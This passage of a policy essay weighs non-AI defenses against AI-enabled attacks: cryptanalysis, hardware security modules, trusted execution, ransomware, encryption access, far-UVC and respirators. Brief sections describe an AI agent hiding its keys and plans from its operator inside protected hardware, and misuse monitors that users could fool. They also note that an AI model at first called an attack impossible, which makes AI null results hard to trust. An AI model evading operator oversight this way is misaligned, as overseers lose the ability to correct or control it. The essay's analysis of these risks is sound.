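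| LEA, a cipher for small devices, 13 of 24 rounds | $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ steps | Fewer than $2^{30}$ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | More than $2^{70}$ pairs of messages and $2^{90}$ decryptions | Practical |

The AES result is furthest from a real threat. The victim would have to encrypt about $6 \times 10^{32}$ bytes of the attacker's choosing, billions of times more data than people produce in a year, and the full cipher has three more rounds than the version attacked. The LEA result is more striking because it made an impossible attack easy. The full cipher still has eleven more rounds, and nobody knows how quickly better models could extend the attack to them.

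In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI developer had broken 2048-bit RSA. According to Metz, nearly two dozen cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess any real breaks. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but no attack on RSA.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, for a fixed number of structured blocks of size $n$, the attack takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, so making the blocks bigger adds much less protection than experts had believed. But ML-KEM keeps $n$ at 256 and gets stronger by adding blocks. At those sizes, the new attack is far slower than older ones, which are already impractical. CIRG estimates that $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM with the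 new attack. Since $2^{1000} = 256^{125}$, the attack's exponent is above 125, and researchers would have to reduce it to 16 to bring the attack down to $2^{128}$ operations.

Anthropic found no better attack on lattice methods that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the unstructured methods. It also expects researchers to improve the attack on structured lattices soon, and mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and build on the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic said its results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*. Buterin called the findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious" and wants backup methods.

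The attack bears on the debate over whether to use ML-KEM alone or together with an elliptic-curve method. In June, a supporter of using it alone pointed out that no known attack exploited ML-KEM's structure to beat general lattice attacks at the sizes in use. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein objected on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that this covered only a small part of the risk. The supporter's statement is still true, since the new attack is slower than general attacks at those sizes. But it shows that the structure helps attackers in principle, which supports Bernstein's caution.

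A hybrid method combines two methods, so an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing in the next decade, the chance that both fail would be 0.25%. The real chance is probably higher, because the same AI models will search both for weaknesses. A large quantum computer would also break the elliptic-curve part, leaving only ML-KEM. CIRG therefore encourages hybrids whose parts rely on different mathematics, and systems whose owners can replace a method quickly.

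On December 2, three US agencies, including the NSA, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption (The Free Press Journal, *AI Fear*). The agencies' wording could cover discoveries beyond the published lattice work, but outsiders cannot judge how serious those would be without the details.

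It is also hard to know how far to trust a report that AI found nothing. When an Anthropic researcher first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, it answered that this was impossible. It found its idea only after he repeatedly told it to look for something new, and then it worked for three days with almost no further help. If the work had stopped at the first answer, it would have produced a reassuring null result. CIRG asks AI developers to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, so that others can weigh such results.

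Checking a discovery can take longer than making it. Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A practical attack is much easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. Criminals care only about practical attacks, so slow checking delays defenders more than criminals.

AI also helps defenders. Metz reports that Google researchers used it to prove mathematically that the protocol behind the messaging app Signal is secure. Such proofs still assume that the underlying problems are hard to solve. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography are the only thing that would make people trust it more. People use AI in this defense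 only when they choose and test the methods, but an attacker with a better model may later find a flaw that the testing missed.

### How a hardware security module works

This mathematics doesn't help if a thief copies the key. On an ordinary server, a program that signs documents has the private key in its memory, so anyone who takes over the server can read the key. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device that holds the key. Banks use HSMs to process card payments, and the companies that certify websites use them to sign certificates.

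1. A random-number generator inside the device creates the key. No person or outside computer ever sees it.
2. The device stores the key and marks it as not exportable. Owners who need a backup can copy it only in encrypted form, to another HSM.
3. When a program on a server needs a signature, it proves its identity to the device and sends a fingerprint of the document.
4. The device checks whether that program may use that key, computes the signature internally, and returns only the result.
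5. If sensors detect someone opening the case, the device erases its keys.

Laboratories test these devices against FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard with four levels.

| Level | What the device must do, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Use approved algorithms correctly, with no special physical protection |
| 2 | Show visible signs of tampering and check the operator's role |
| 3 | Erase keys when someone opens the case and check each operator's identity |
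| 4 | Detect intrusion from any direction, withstand abnormal voltage and temperature, and require more than one proof of identity |

The certificate applies to a particular version of the device's firmware. An owner who installs an urgent fix may have to run an uncertified version until a laboratory has tested it. This could become a serious problem if AI starts finding flaws in firmware as fast as it has in browsers.

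### Using a key without taking it

A hardware security module (HSM) signs whatever an authorized program submits. An intruder who takes over that program can get valid signatures on anything, even though the key never leaves the device. If the device signs 1,000 documents a second, eight hours of undetected access yields 28.8 million signatures. The HSM still helps, because the intruder can no longer sign once the owner cuts off access, whereas a thief with a copy of the key could go on signing from anywhere.

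In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and reached the servers that sent requests to its hardware security modules. The intruder obtained more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone then used to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. The company went bankrupt within weeks.

Attackers can also succeed by deceiving the people who approve requests. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without removing any keys from the hardware devices that held them. Several employees had to approve each large transfer with keys in separate devices. The thieves tampered with the website that displayed the transfers, so the employees believed they were approving a routine payment.

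Owners can limit this damage without any AI. A cap of 100 signatures an hour would have reduced the 28.8 million in the example to 800. For large transfers, a device can show the amount and destination on its own screen and delay the transfer by a day. Many owners leave these rules out because they make signing slower and less convenient.

### The Microsoft key

In 2023, hackers whom US officials link to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which identify users to an email server, and could use it to make their own tokens.

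The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the intrusion. The company replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because a replacement had contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a software mistake made the email service accept it for government and business accounts.

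When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. It has since moved these keys into HSMs that replace them automatically. An HSM would have made the theft much harder, but it would not have corrected the mistake that let a consumer key open a government mailbox. AI tools could help attackers find either kind of weakness. They could also have helped Microsoft find the software mistake first, but Microsoft could have retired the old key on time without AI.

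### Flaws inside certified devices

A certified device can still generate weak keys, because certification shows only that it passed a laboratory's tests. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that certified chips from the manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys since 2012. The chips chose prime numbers from a much smaller set than they should have, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public one, even though the chip never released the private key. The researchers estimated that this would cost tens of thousands of dollars for a 2048-bit key. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards that used the chips.

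In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed that another Infineon mistake had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. The chips took slightly different amounts of time to compute different signatures, which leaked information about the private key. The flaw affected popular physical login keys. An attacker has to steal the login key, open it, and record its electromagnetic signals with equipment costing about €11,000, so the flaw does not make phishing easier. The manufacturer corrected it in new login keys, but owners of old ones cannot update them.

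Attackers can exploit some flaws in hardware security modules (HSMs) without physical access. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, who worked for the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, demonstrated attacks on an HSM whose manufacturer supplies large banks and cloud companies. They took control of the device over the network, without logging in, and extracted every secret in it. They exploited memory errors in its firmware, the type of mistake that Rust's compiler is designed to reject.

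Better AI probably makes all three kinds of flaw easier to find. The weak RSA keys had a pattern that anyone could have detected in public data, and firmware bugs resemble the ones that Mythos Preview already finds in other software. Manufacturers can run the same search before they sell a device, and they have a strong reason to, since a customer may keep an HSM for ten years.

### Trusted execution environments

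Trusted execution environments offer a cheaper version of this protection inside ordinary processors. For example, a hospital might want to process patient records on a rented cloud server without letting the cloud company read them. The processor encrypts the program's memory, and a key built into the chip signs a statement identifying the program. The hospital checks the statement before sending any records.

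In 2025, several research teams defeated this protection by putting a small device between the processor and its memory chips. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built its device for about $50. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University spent under $1,000 and attacked the newest generation of memory. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time, so someone who can watch or replay the memory traffic can learn what it contains. The Georgia Tech and Purdue team recovered the keys that sign the processor's statements, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

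Intel and AMD say they did not design these processors to withstand this kind of physical attack. That matters little to a customer worried only about remote hackers, who cannot attach anything to the machine, but it is a serious problem for a customer who needs protection from the machine's owner. Buterin's chip for pausing industrial AI would have the same weakness, because the owners it restrains would have it in their own buildings. An HSM at level 3 or 4 should do better because it erases its keys when it detects tampering, while the Intel and AMD processors have no comparable sensors.

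### Which failures better AI makes more likely

An attacker will usually take the cheapest route to a forged signature or a readable file. In terms of the offense-defense balance, the cost of attack is roughly

$$C_A = \min(c_{\text{math}},\ c_{\text{code}},\ c_{\text{people}},\ c_{\text{physical}}),$$

where the four costs are those of breaking the mathematics, exploiting a software flaw, deceiving someone with access, and tampering with the hardware. Suppose they are $10 billion, $1 million, $100,000 and $500,000. If AI makes software attacks and deception ten times cheaper, $C_A$ falls from $100,000 to $10,000. A stronger cipher would not change that at all. These figures are invented, but the order seems right for most organizations, and the Microsoft, DigiNotar and Bybit thefts all avoided the mathematics.

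AI therefore adds most to the danger from intruders and impostors who get a key used on their behalf. It also makes flaws in firmware and cryptography libraries easier to exploit. AI helps less with physical attacks. A model might help interpret faint signals from a chip, but someone still has to get hold of each victim's chip.

The comparison understates the danger of a mathematical break. As *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) points out, one break simultaneously defeats every system that uses the method, and may also expose old data. Spread over 100 million victims, the $10 billion in the example comes to $100 each, which makes it the cheapest attack per victim. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 to find. A comparable attack on RSA or ML-KEM is much less likely to exist, given how many people have looked for one, but it would do far more damage than any single stolen key.

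## Whether these defenses can themselves be turned to harm

Much of the case for AI-free defenses is that they avoid capability spillover, since money spent on lamps or masks does not make AI systems more capable. But criminals can misuse a defense, a government that feels safe at home may become more willing to attack, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Encryption and secure hardware pose more of these risks than lamps and respirators do.

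### Where the money goes

A far-UVC grant pays for lamps, safety studies and trials that measure infections. The closest link to AI is that chipmakers print circuits with excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet light from gas mixtures similar to those in the lamps. But chipmakers already have far better light sources than a ceiling lamp, so they would learn almost nothing from the research. Respirator grants don't fund model training either. A respirator stockpile could arguably speed up AI by keeping chip factories open through a pandemic, but so could anything else that keeps a society running.

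Whether memory-safe code also helps advance AI depends on who writes it. Engineers who write new parts of Android in Rust do not improve any model, but a company that uses AI agents to convert its old code pays an AI developer. Research funding may matter more than these fees. DARPA's TRACTOR programme pays teams to build AI systems that translate whole C programs correctly, and its evaluators have published a benchmark for measuring progress. AI developers want models with similar skills to automate their own research, but they already spend so heavily on coding models that one government programme probably adds little. A funder who wants to avoid even that small contribution can pay people to rewrite the most exposed parsers or work on the compiler.

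Designing a new cipher mostly takes mathematicians and time. Testing ciphers with AI models brings some money to AI developers, but the search that broke HAWK used an existing model.

### Secure hardware for AI companies

Hardware that guards secrets is the hard case, because AI companies need it too. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to strip out its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how a company could prevent this theft. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defined five security levels, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI,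 a company at level 1 can fend off amateurs, level 3 concerns cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a nation state has made its priority target.

According to SecurityWeek, RAND's team concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years. One such measure is hardware that decrypts the model's weights only inside itself, runs the model there, and never lets a readable copy out.

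*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the top security level into requirements for data centers. Anthropic has published design principles for "confidential inference", which means running a model inside a trusted execution environment. This can hide the model's weights, the customer's exchanges with it, or both.

This hardware protects the public as well as the company, because a criminal or a hostile state that can't steal a model has to build one or buy access. But it also makes AI easier to sell. A bank that now refuses to send its records to an AI company might agree if the company had no way to read them. Better protection also makes models more profitable to train, since a company earns less from a model that rivals copy within months.

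The extra spending on AI could be much larger than the grant that caused it. As an invented example, suppose confidential inference would bring one developer $2 billion a year from customers who now refuse to buy, and the developer would spend half of it on training. If a $10 million grant made the technology available a month earlier, the developer would earn about $167 million more and put about $83 million of that into training, eight times the grant. If AI companies would have built the hardware just as quickly with their own money, the grant would cause no extra spending, but it would also have no benefit.

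On the other hand, strict security probably slows research, because researchers must work on isolated networks and have every transfer inspected. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for standards that are "productivity-optimised", which suggests concern about this slowdown. If such standards succeed, a company could have the protection with less of the delay.

Hardware also cannot protect everything that gives a company its lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that leaks of the methods and know-how behind better models could erode technological leads and lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. It identifies 44 ways to attack these insights, some of which can be leaked in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. A funder who pays for secure AI chips to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading should therefore expect only part of that benefit.

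A hardware security module (HSM) that signs a hospital's login tokens carries little risk of spillover, because it can't run a large model. An AI company may keep the key to its encrypted weights in an HSM, but it can already buy one. Most of the risk comes from protected areas built into AI chips. Buterin's pause button and treaty inspections would need some of the same technology, so advocates of restraint have a reason to fund it anyway. They could ask for the parts that AI companies have little reason to build, such as sensors that detect tampering by a chip's owner.

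### Ransomware

Encryption can also lock out the data's owner if somebody else has the key. An early extortion program, the AIDS Information Trojan, encrypted a user's hard drive after 90 restarts and demanded a license fee. It failed because an expert could find the decryption key inside the program.

Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, explained how an attacker could avoid this mistake. The victim can read everything in the malicious program, including any secret key. But if the program contains only a public key, it can lock files that only the holder of the private key can unlock. They also proved that a victim with unlimited computing power could undo anything the attacker could, so the attacker's advantage comes entirely from the difficulty of computing a private key from a public one.

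Twenty-one years later, the two looked back on the idea in Communications of the ACM's *Cryptovirology* and described the method that criminals had since adopted:

1. The attacker creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the program.
2. On each computer it infects, the program makes a random secret key and encrypts the files with it.
3. It encrypts that secret key with the public key, erases the original, and shows a ransom note.
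4. The victim pays and sends the encrypted secret key. The attacker unlocks it with the private key and sends it back.

A ransomware attacker never shares the private key, and one victim's secret key cannot decrypt another victim's files. Better AI does not help the victim recover the files, for the same reason it does not help a thief read an encrypted laptop. A large quantum computer could one day compute the private key from the public one and decrypt files locked with today's methods. Criminals who adopt post-quantum encryption will prevent this.

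In 2017 Young and Yung cited an estimate that ransomware was a $1-billion-a-year industry. Victims paid roughly $820 million in 2025, about 8% less than the year before, although claimed attacks rose by about half, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis, cited in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29%. Chainalysis expects late additions to bring the total to around $900 million or more, which could erase most or all of the decline.

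Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted files paid. Attackers encrypted data in only 56% of the attacks it covered, so if nobody else paid, about 27% of all victims did, which is close to the Chainalysis figure. The report puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, so ransoms are only part of the damage. Sophos sells security products and benefits from alarming results.

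All this counts against the invention of cryptography but hardly at all against new spending on it, because criminals already have everything they need in free software. In 1996, Young and Yung wanted tight control over access to cryptographic tools, which no government could now achieve. They also noted that a victim with a backup can restore the files. A backup disconnected from the network works without AI and holds up however good the attacker's AI is, but it does not help if the attacker has also copied the files and threatens to publish them.

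### Malware in Rust

Criminals use Rust for some of the same reasons other programmers do. BlackCat, a ransomware group, had attacked at least 60 organizations by March 2022, and an FBI alert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *FBI releases new details of BlackCat/ALPHV ransomware* described it as the first ransomware group to succeed with Rust. The makers of the Hive ransomware rewrote it in Rust that June. Microsoft's *Unveiling RIFT* (2025) describes growing use of Rust by both state-backed groups and criminals seeking money.

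Malware written in Rust is harder for investigators to analyze. Microsoft's analysts had an AI assistant write a small program that downloads data and saves it to a file, then compiled a C++ version and a Rust version. The C++ version had fewer than 100 functions and was under 20 kilobytes, while the Rust version had almost 10,000 functions and was over 3 megabytes. Nearly all of the extra functions were library code, which an analyst has to separate from the attacker's code.

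That difference comes mainly from how the two programs got their libraries, not from memory safety. Rust normally packs every library into the finished program, while the analysts let the C++ program load its libraries from the operating system. A criminal could pack libraries into a C++ program too. In response, Microsoft released RIFT, a free tool that works out which compiler and libraries a Rust program used, rebuilds them, and labels the matching functions. It compares patterns and uses no AI model.

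Rust may also leave fewer mistakes in malware for investigators to exploit. Still, attackers wrote damaging programs in C for decades, and they would keep writing them even if Google and DARPA stopped funding Rust. Defenders spend some extra hours analyzing Rust malware, but Rust leaves phones and servers with fewer of the memory errors that let intruders in.

### Police and privacy

Encryption also hides criminals' messages from the police, and governments have been trying to get around it since the 1990s. The Clinton administration proposed key escrow, under which the state would supply citizens with strong encryption but keep the ability to decrypt what they wrote. The policy failed, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control* concludes that the decisive factor was industry's argument that escrow would slow the global growth of American technology companies.

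Prominent cryptographers published a technical case against government access schemes in 1997. Several of them did so again when the FBI's director and the British prime minister renewed the demand for access. The subtitle of *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes government access as "mandating insecurity".

An escrow key is an additional way in. If $C_A$ is the cost of the cheapest existing attack and $c_{\text{escrow}}$ is the cost of stealing or misusing the government's key, the new cost of attack is

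$$C_A' = \min(C_A,\ c_{\text{escrow}}),$$

which can never be higher than before. Suppose it costs $100,000 to break into one person's phone and $50 million to steal the master key. The key is a bad bargain for a thief who wants one person's messages, but if it opens 10 million phones it costs $5 each. Putting it in an HSM would not solve the problem, because an intruder could still submit requests through an authorized program. AI that makes intrusion and impersonation cheaper makes escrow more dangerous than it was in the 1990s.

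The police also have a serious case. In a 2024 joint declaration, the European Police Chiefs argued that investigators need lawful access to suspects' data, and that technology companies need to be able to find illegal activity on their own services, especially to protect children. The argument extends to engineered pandemics, since plotters could organize one over encrypted messages. Careful plotters could switch to free encryption software that no company controls, so a rule for large companies would mostly catch careless ones, but many of the criminals police catch are careless.

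Neither side has won the dispute over access to encrypted data. In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted cloud backups, and the next month Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. Britain dropped the order after months of negotiation with the United States, then issued another that covered only British customers. In November 2026 a tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had issued an order, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. The ruling leaves the order in force, and the final hearing should take place in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*.

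The European Commission is preparing a "Technology Roadmap" to identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully while safeguarding cybersecurity. Civil-society groups, companies and security experts objected in an open letter (Statewatch, *"Deep concern" over EU's plan "to weaken or circumvent encryption"*). The Commission also plans to fund new decryption capacities for Europol, the EU's police agency, for use after 2030, taking quantum computing into account. Post-quantum encryption is designed to resist that kind of decryption, so public money could fund both the encryption and the effort to break it.

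### Hardware that hides what it runs

A trusted execution environment that protects a hospital's records from its cloud provider would also protect an AI agent from the person who operates it. The agent could create the keys to its own bank or cryptocurrency account inside the protected area, and the operator would then be unable to read those keys, change the agent's instructions or see its plans.

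Someone might set up an agent this way for honest reasons, such as proving to investors that nobody can interfere with a trading program. The operator can still cut the power, but if copies of the agent run in several countries under different operators, that stops only one copy. An operator with physical access to the machine may also be able to break in, using attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025. But if engineers block those attacks to protect hospitals, they will also block them for such agents.

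Confidential inference raises a similar problem for AI companies. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to catch misuse of its biology models. If the hardware hides customers' questions from the company, it can't monitor them unless it puts an automatic check inside the protected area. That check would probably be another AI model, which a clever user might fool.

### Lamps and masks in the wrong hands

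Far-UVC has no obvious comparable misuse. Someone could injure people in a room by removing a lamp's filter or running it so brightly that ozone builds up. But conventional germicidal lamps have been on sale for decades and harm skin and eyes more readily, so an attacker gains no new ability from far-UVC. A saboteur could also take over networked lamps and turn them off without anyone noticing. Manufacturers can prevent remote takeover by leaving out the network connection, and excessive brightness by fixing the maximum output in the lamp's electronics.

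Corsi and colleagues argue that whether an AI system serves attack or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. Those choices matter much less for a defense such as a ceiling lamp.

Respirators can protect someone who is making a weapon, but a small group of attackers needs only a few and can buy them at a hardware store. A national stockpile would therefore help only attackers who have millions of people to protect, which means governments.

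### When protection makes attack safer

In a security dilemma, as political scientists use the term, one state's effort to make itself safer endangers another. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) takes the concept from Robert Jervis's 1978 work. A state that can't tell whether its neighbor is preparing to defend itself or to attack may arm itself just in case, and the neighbor may respond by arming too.

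Missile defense is the standard example of a defense that can help an attacker. Suppose two countries each have 100 nuclear missiles, and one of them builds 15 interceptors. If the other country attacks first, 85 of its missiles get through, so the interceptors hardly matter. But if the country with the interceptors attacks first and destroys 80 missiles on the ground, only 20 are left to retaliate, and the interceptors may stop 15 of those. The interceptors are therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972, largely for this reason. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

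Protective equipment has also been used to support attacks. Armies that used poison gas in the First World War gave masks to their own soldiers, who might have to cross contaminated ground. Several states with chemical or biological weapons programmes later developed protective clothing or vaccines alongside the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows work for protective purposes, and it has no inspection system to distinguish protective work from weapons work.

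A contagious weapon can also spread back to the country that released it. Protection at home makes that less of a deterrent. Let $G$ be what the attacker would gain from harming an unprotected rival, $H$ the harm to itself if the disease came back, and $F$ its other costs, such as the risk of retaliation. If measures block a share $q$ of the harm in the rival's country and a share $p$ in the attacker's, the attacker's net gain is

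$$(1-q)\,G - (1-p)\,H - F.$$

The table uses invented values of $G = 100$, $H = 80$ and $F = 40$. In it, the measures block 75% of the harm, in line with the fourfold cut in transmission that Buterin hopes for from cleaner air.

| Who has the protection | Gain from harming the rival | Harm at home | Other costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 80 | 40 | −20 |
| Attacker only | 100 | 20 | 40 | +40 |
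| Both countries | 25 | 20 | 40 | −35 |
| Rival only | 25 | 80 | 40 | −95 |

An attack with a disease that would otherwise hurt the attacker more than it helped can become worthwhile if only the attacker is protected. When both countries have protection, attacking is less worthwhile than when neither did. A country that builds up lamps and respirators therefore has a security reason, as well as a humanitarian one, to help others get them. This reasoning does not apply to a terrorist group that does not care whether the disease spreads back to its own members.

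Kot argues that how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military use depends on a country's politics as well as on the technology, which suggests other ways a country might reassure a rival. In China, close ties between the state, private firms and the military made American officials doubt that exports would stay in civilian hands, and the United States moved from controls on particular buyers to restrictions on the whole country. Kot's thesis covers a single case and concerns chips and AI, but the reasoning also applies to these defenses. Lamps in schools and restaurants have an obvious everyday use. Respirators under army control look more suspicious than the same respirators at water plants. A secret stock of vaccine against one rare strain would look much worse, because it suggests that its owner expects that strain.

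Cyber defense poses a similar dilemma, because a country whose power grid is hard to hack has less to fear from retaliation if it attacks another country's. But the best protections spread by default, since anyone, including a rival, can download the Rust compiler or read NIST's encryption standards. Secure AI chips are harder for rivals to get, because only a few companies make them and governments restrict exports of the most advanced ones. If one country could secure its strongest models while stealing everyone else's, its rivals would have good reason to worry.

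### Could defenses make people careless?

If governments stocked respirators and cleaned the air, an AI company might feel freer to release a model that can answer advanced questions about viruses, and a government might relax its rules on dangerous research. Economists call this risk compensation.

The best-known evidence on whether protection makes people take more risks comes from cars. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that wider use of seat belts did reduce deaths, though by less than the US government had claimed. They found no significant sign of riskier driving. In medicine, some studies of people taking drugs that prevent HIV found less condom use and more of certain other infections, but the drugs still prevented many HIV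 infections.

Whether compensation cancels a benefit depends on how strong the defense is. If it removes a share $d$ of the harm from each risky act, and people respond by taking a share $x$ more risks, the total harm changes by a factor of

$$(1-d)(1+x).$$

If a defense blocks a fraction $d$ of the harm and leads people to take a fraction $x$ more risks, it does net harm only if $x$ is greater than $d/(1-d)$. A measure that blocks 75% of the harm still helps unless people take more than four times as many risks. A measure that blocks 9%, the difference in the Australian care-home trial of ultraviolet light, does net harm once people take 10% more risks. The main concern is therefore weak defenses that look impressive. For example, a hospital could end up worse off if it trusts a protected processor and sends its records to a careless cloud company.

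People who are protected against one kind of mistake can become less careful and make more of another kind. The conversion of Bun to Rust may be an example. Because Rust protects against memory errors, Sumner may have been more willing to merge code that nobody had fully read, along with any logic errors in it. The reverse may happen in Rust's unsafe blocks, where programmers have less protection and seem to take more care.

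Nobody has measured whether defenses change the decisions of AI developers and governments, so the claim that defenses encourage them to take more risks rests on argument alone. The argument has some force, because the people who take the risk may not be the ones who bear it. A company would profit from releasing the model, while people in countries without lamps or respirators would bear the danger, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. But governments have been careless about pandemics even without good defenses to rely on, as the neglect of the American and Canadian mask stockpiles showed. Competition also gives AI companies a much stronger reason to hurry than a stockpile of respirators does.

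Unlike seat belts, some of these defenses also go unnoticed, and people can hardly take more risks because of a compiler check or an air filter they don't know about. For respirators and lamps, the sensible precaution is to publish what they can and can't do, and to set the rules on dangerous research and model releases without regard to the size of the stockpile.

### What each defense escapes

A funder judging these harms should consider what the next grant would add. Encryption has done enormous damage through ransomware, but criminals could still use it just as well if all grants for cryptography stopped. Chips that protect AI models have done almost no damage so far, yet a grant that sped up their development could add to the risk.

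| Defense | Capability spillover | Ordinary misuse | Makes attacking safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC | Practically none, because the money buys lamps and trials | Very little, because older lamps are more harmful and already on sale | Only if one side has it alone |
| Respirators | Practically none, because the money buys materials and storage | Very little, because a small group needs few and can already buy them | Yes, if one state equips its own people and nobody else's |
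| Memory-safe code | None when people write it, some when the money improves AI that converts old code | Some, because Rust malware takes longer to analyze | Little, because rivals can use the same languages |
| Cryptography | Little, mostly from testing ciphers with AI models | Large, through ransomware and hidden messages, but new funding adds almost nothing | Little, because the standards are public |
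| Hardware that guards keys | Little for ordinary HSMs, possibly large for protected areas in AI chips | Moderate, because it can hide an AI agent or a customer's misuse | Some, if one country can lock up its AI models and others can't |

Far-UVC and respirators carry almost no dual-use risk in either sense, and sharing them widely addresses most of the strategic danger. Memory-safe code carries nearly as little risk. Cryptography avoids spillover, and the misuse it allows already happens. Secure hardware for AI chips does carry dual-use risk, so a funder who cares most about slowing AI should treat it as spending on AI and ask whether preventing model theft is worth the faster chip sales.

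## Whether they can be in place in time, and who pays

Defenses that do not depend on AI, such as lamps and new ciphers, have to be in place before attackers have models that can do serious harm, though they don't have to improve as AI does.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Epoch AI's broader index of benchmark scores, with data to September 2026, has risen steadily since late 2024.

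Doubling every 4.2 months means a sevenfold gain each year and about 380-fold in three years. The three-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, since METR warned in May that its tasks no longer measure the best models reliably. But a defense that takes three years to install will probably face much better models than Mythos Preview, which is why people who expect strong AI soon doubt that building defenses is enough.

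### Lamps

Far-UVC still needs proof that it prevents infections, agreed exposure limits for eyes, and enough affordable lamps.

Trials that count infections have to wait for winter, when most respiratory infections happen. A richer sponsor can't run a trial through two northern winters in one year, though it could run half the trial in the southern hemisphere. It can also enroll more people. The number needed grows roughly with the square of the precision, so detecting a 10% reduction, about what the Australian trial found, would take about 4,000 to 9,000 people, nine times as many as the 30% reduction that Nix and colleagues planned for. A well-funded trial could enroll them in one winter, while a poorly funded one would need many winters or would miss the effect.

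According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Blueprint Biosecurity announced a five-year research programme in March 2025 that includes the first large randomized trial of far-UVC, in about 50 real-world settings. If the programme stays on schedule, it will finish around 2030. UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) reports that Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, is also paying two teams about $1 million in total to test the light on droplets that people exhale. One of the teams, at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, will study influenza and SARS-CoV-2.

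With funding, researchers could probably answer some of the safety questions about far-UVC within a year or two. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, lists experiments that Blueprint has asked researchers to propose, which would test whether far-UVC irritates the eyes and, if so, at what level, why, and how quickly the discomfort passes. More funding can't shorten a study of ten years of daily exposure, so standards bodies will have to set limits before anyone knows the effects of a working lifetime under the lamps.

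Far-UVC lamps are expensive partly because few people buy them, and a large advance order would give a factory a reason to expand. Some current efforts are very small. Gurevich (2025), in *make and sell far-UVC lamps for air disinfection*, asked for $250,000 on the funding site Manifund and had raised $50,000 with two hours left.

### Masks

Respirators need no further research, and a government could order them tomorrow, but persuading it to do so takes time. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes that one person spend two to three years persuading one country to buy enough good respirators to last its critical workers through a six-month pandemic, and to rotate the stock before it expires. By METR's measure, AI would improve by a factor of about 50 to 380 in that time.

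Private funding could avoid most of that wait. Giving every US critical-infrastructure worker an elastomeric respirator would cost $2.5 billion, or $250 million a year over the masks' ten-year life, not counting replacement filters. Employers would still have to store the masks, but if someone paid for the months of fit testing, it could be done during ordinary working weeks, long before an outbreak.

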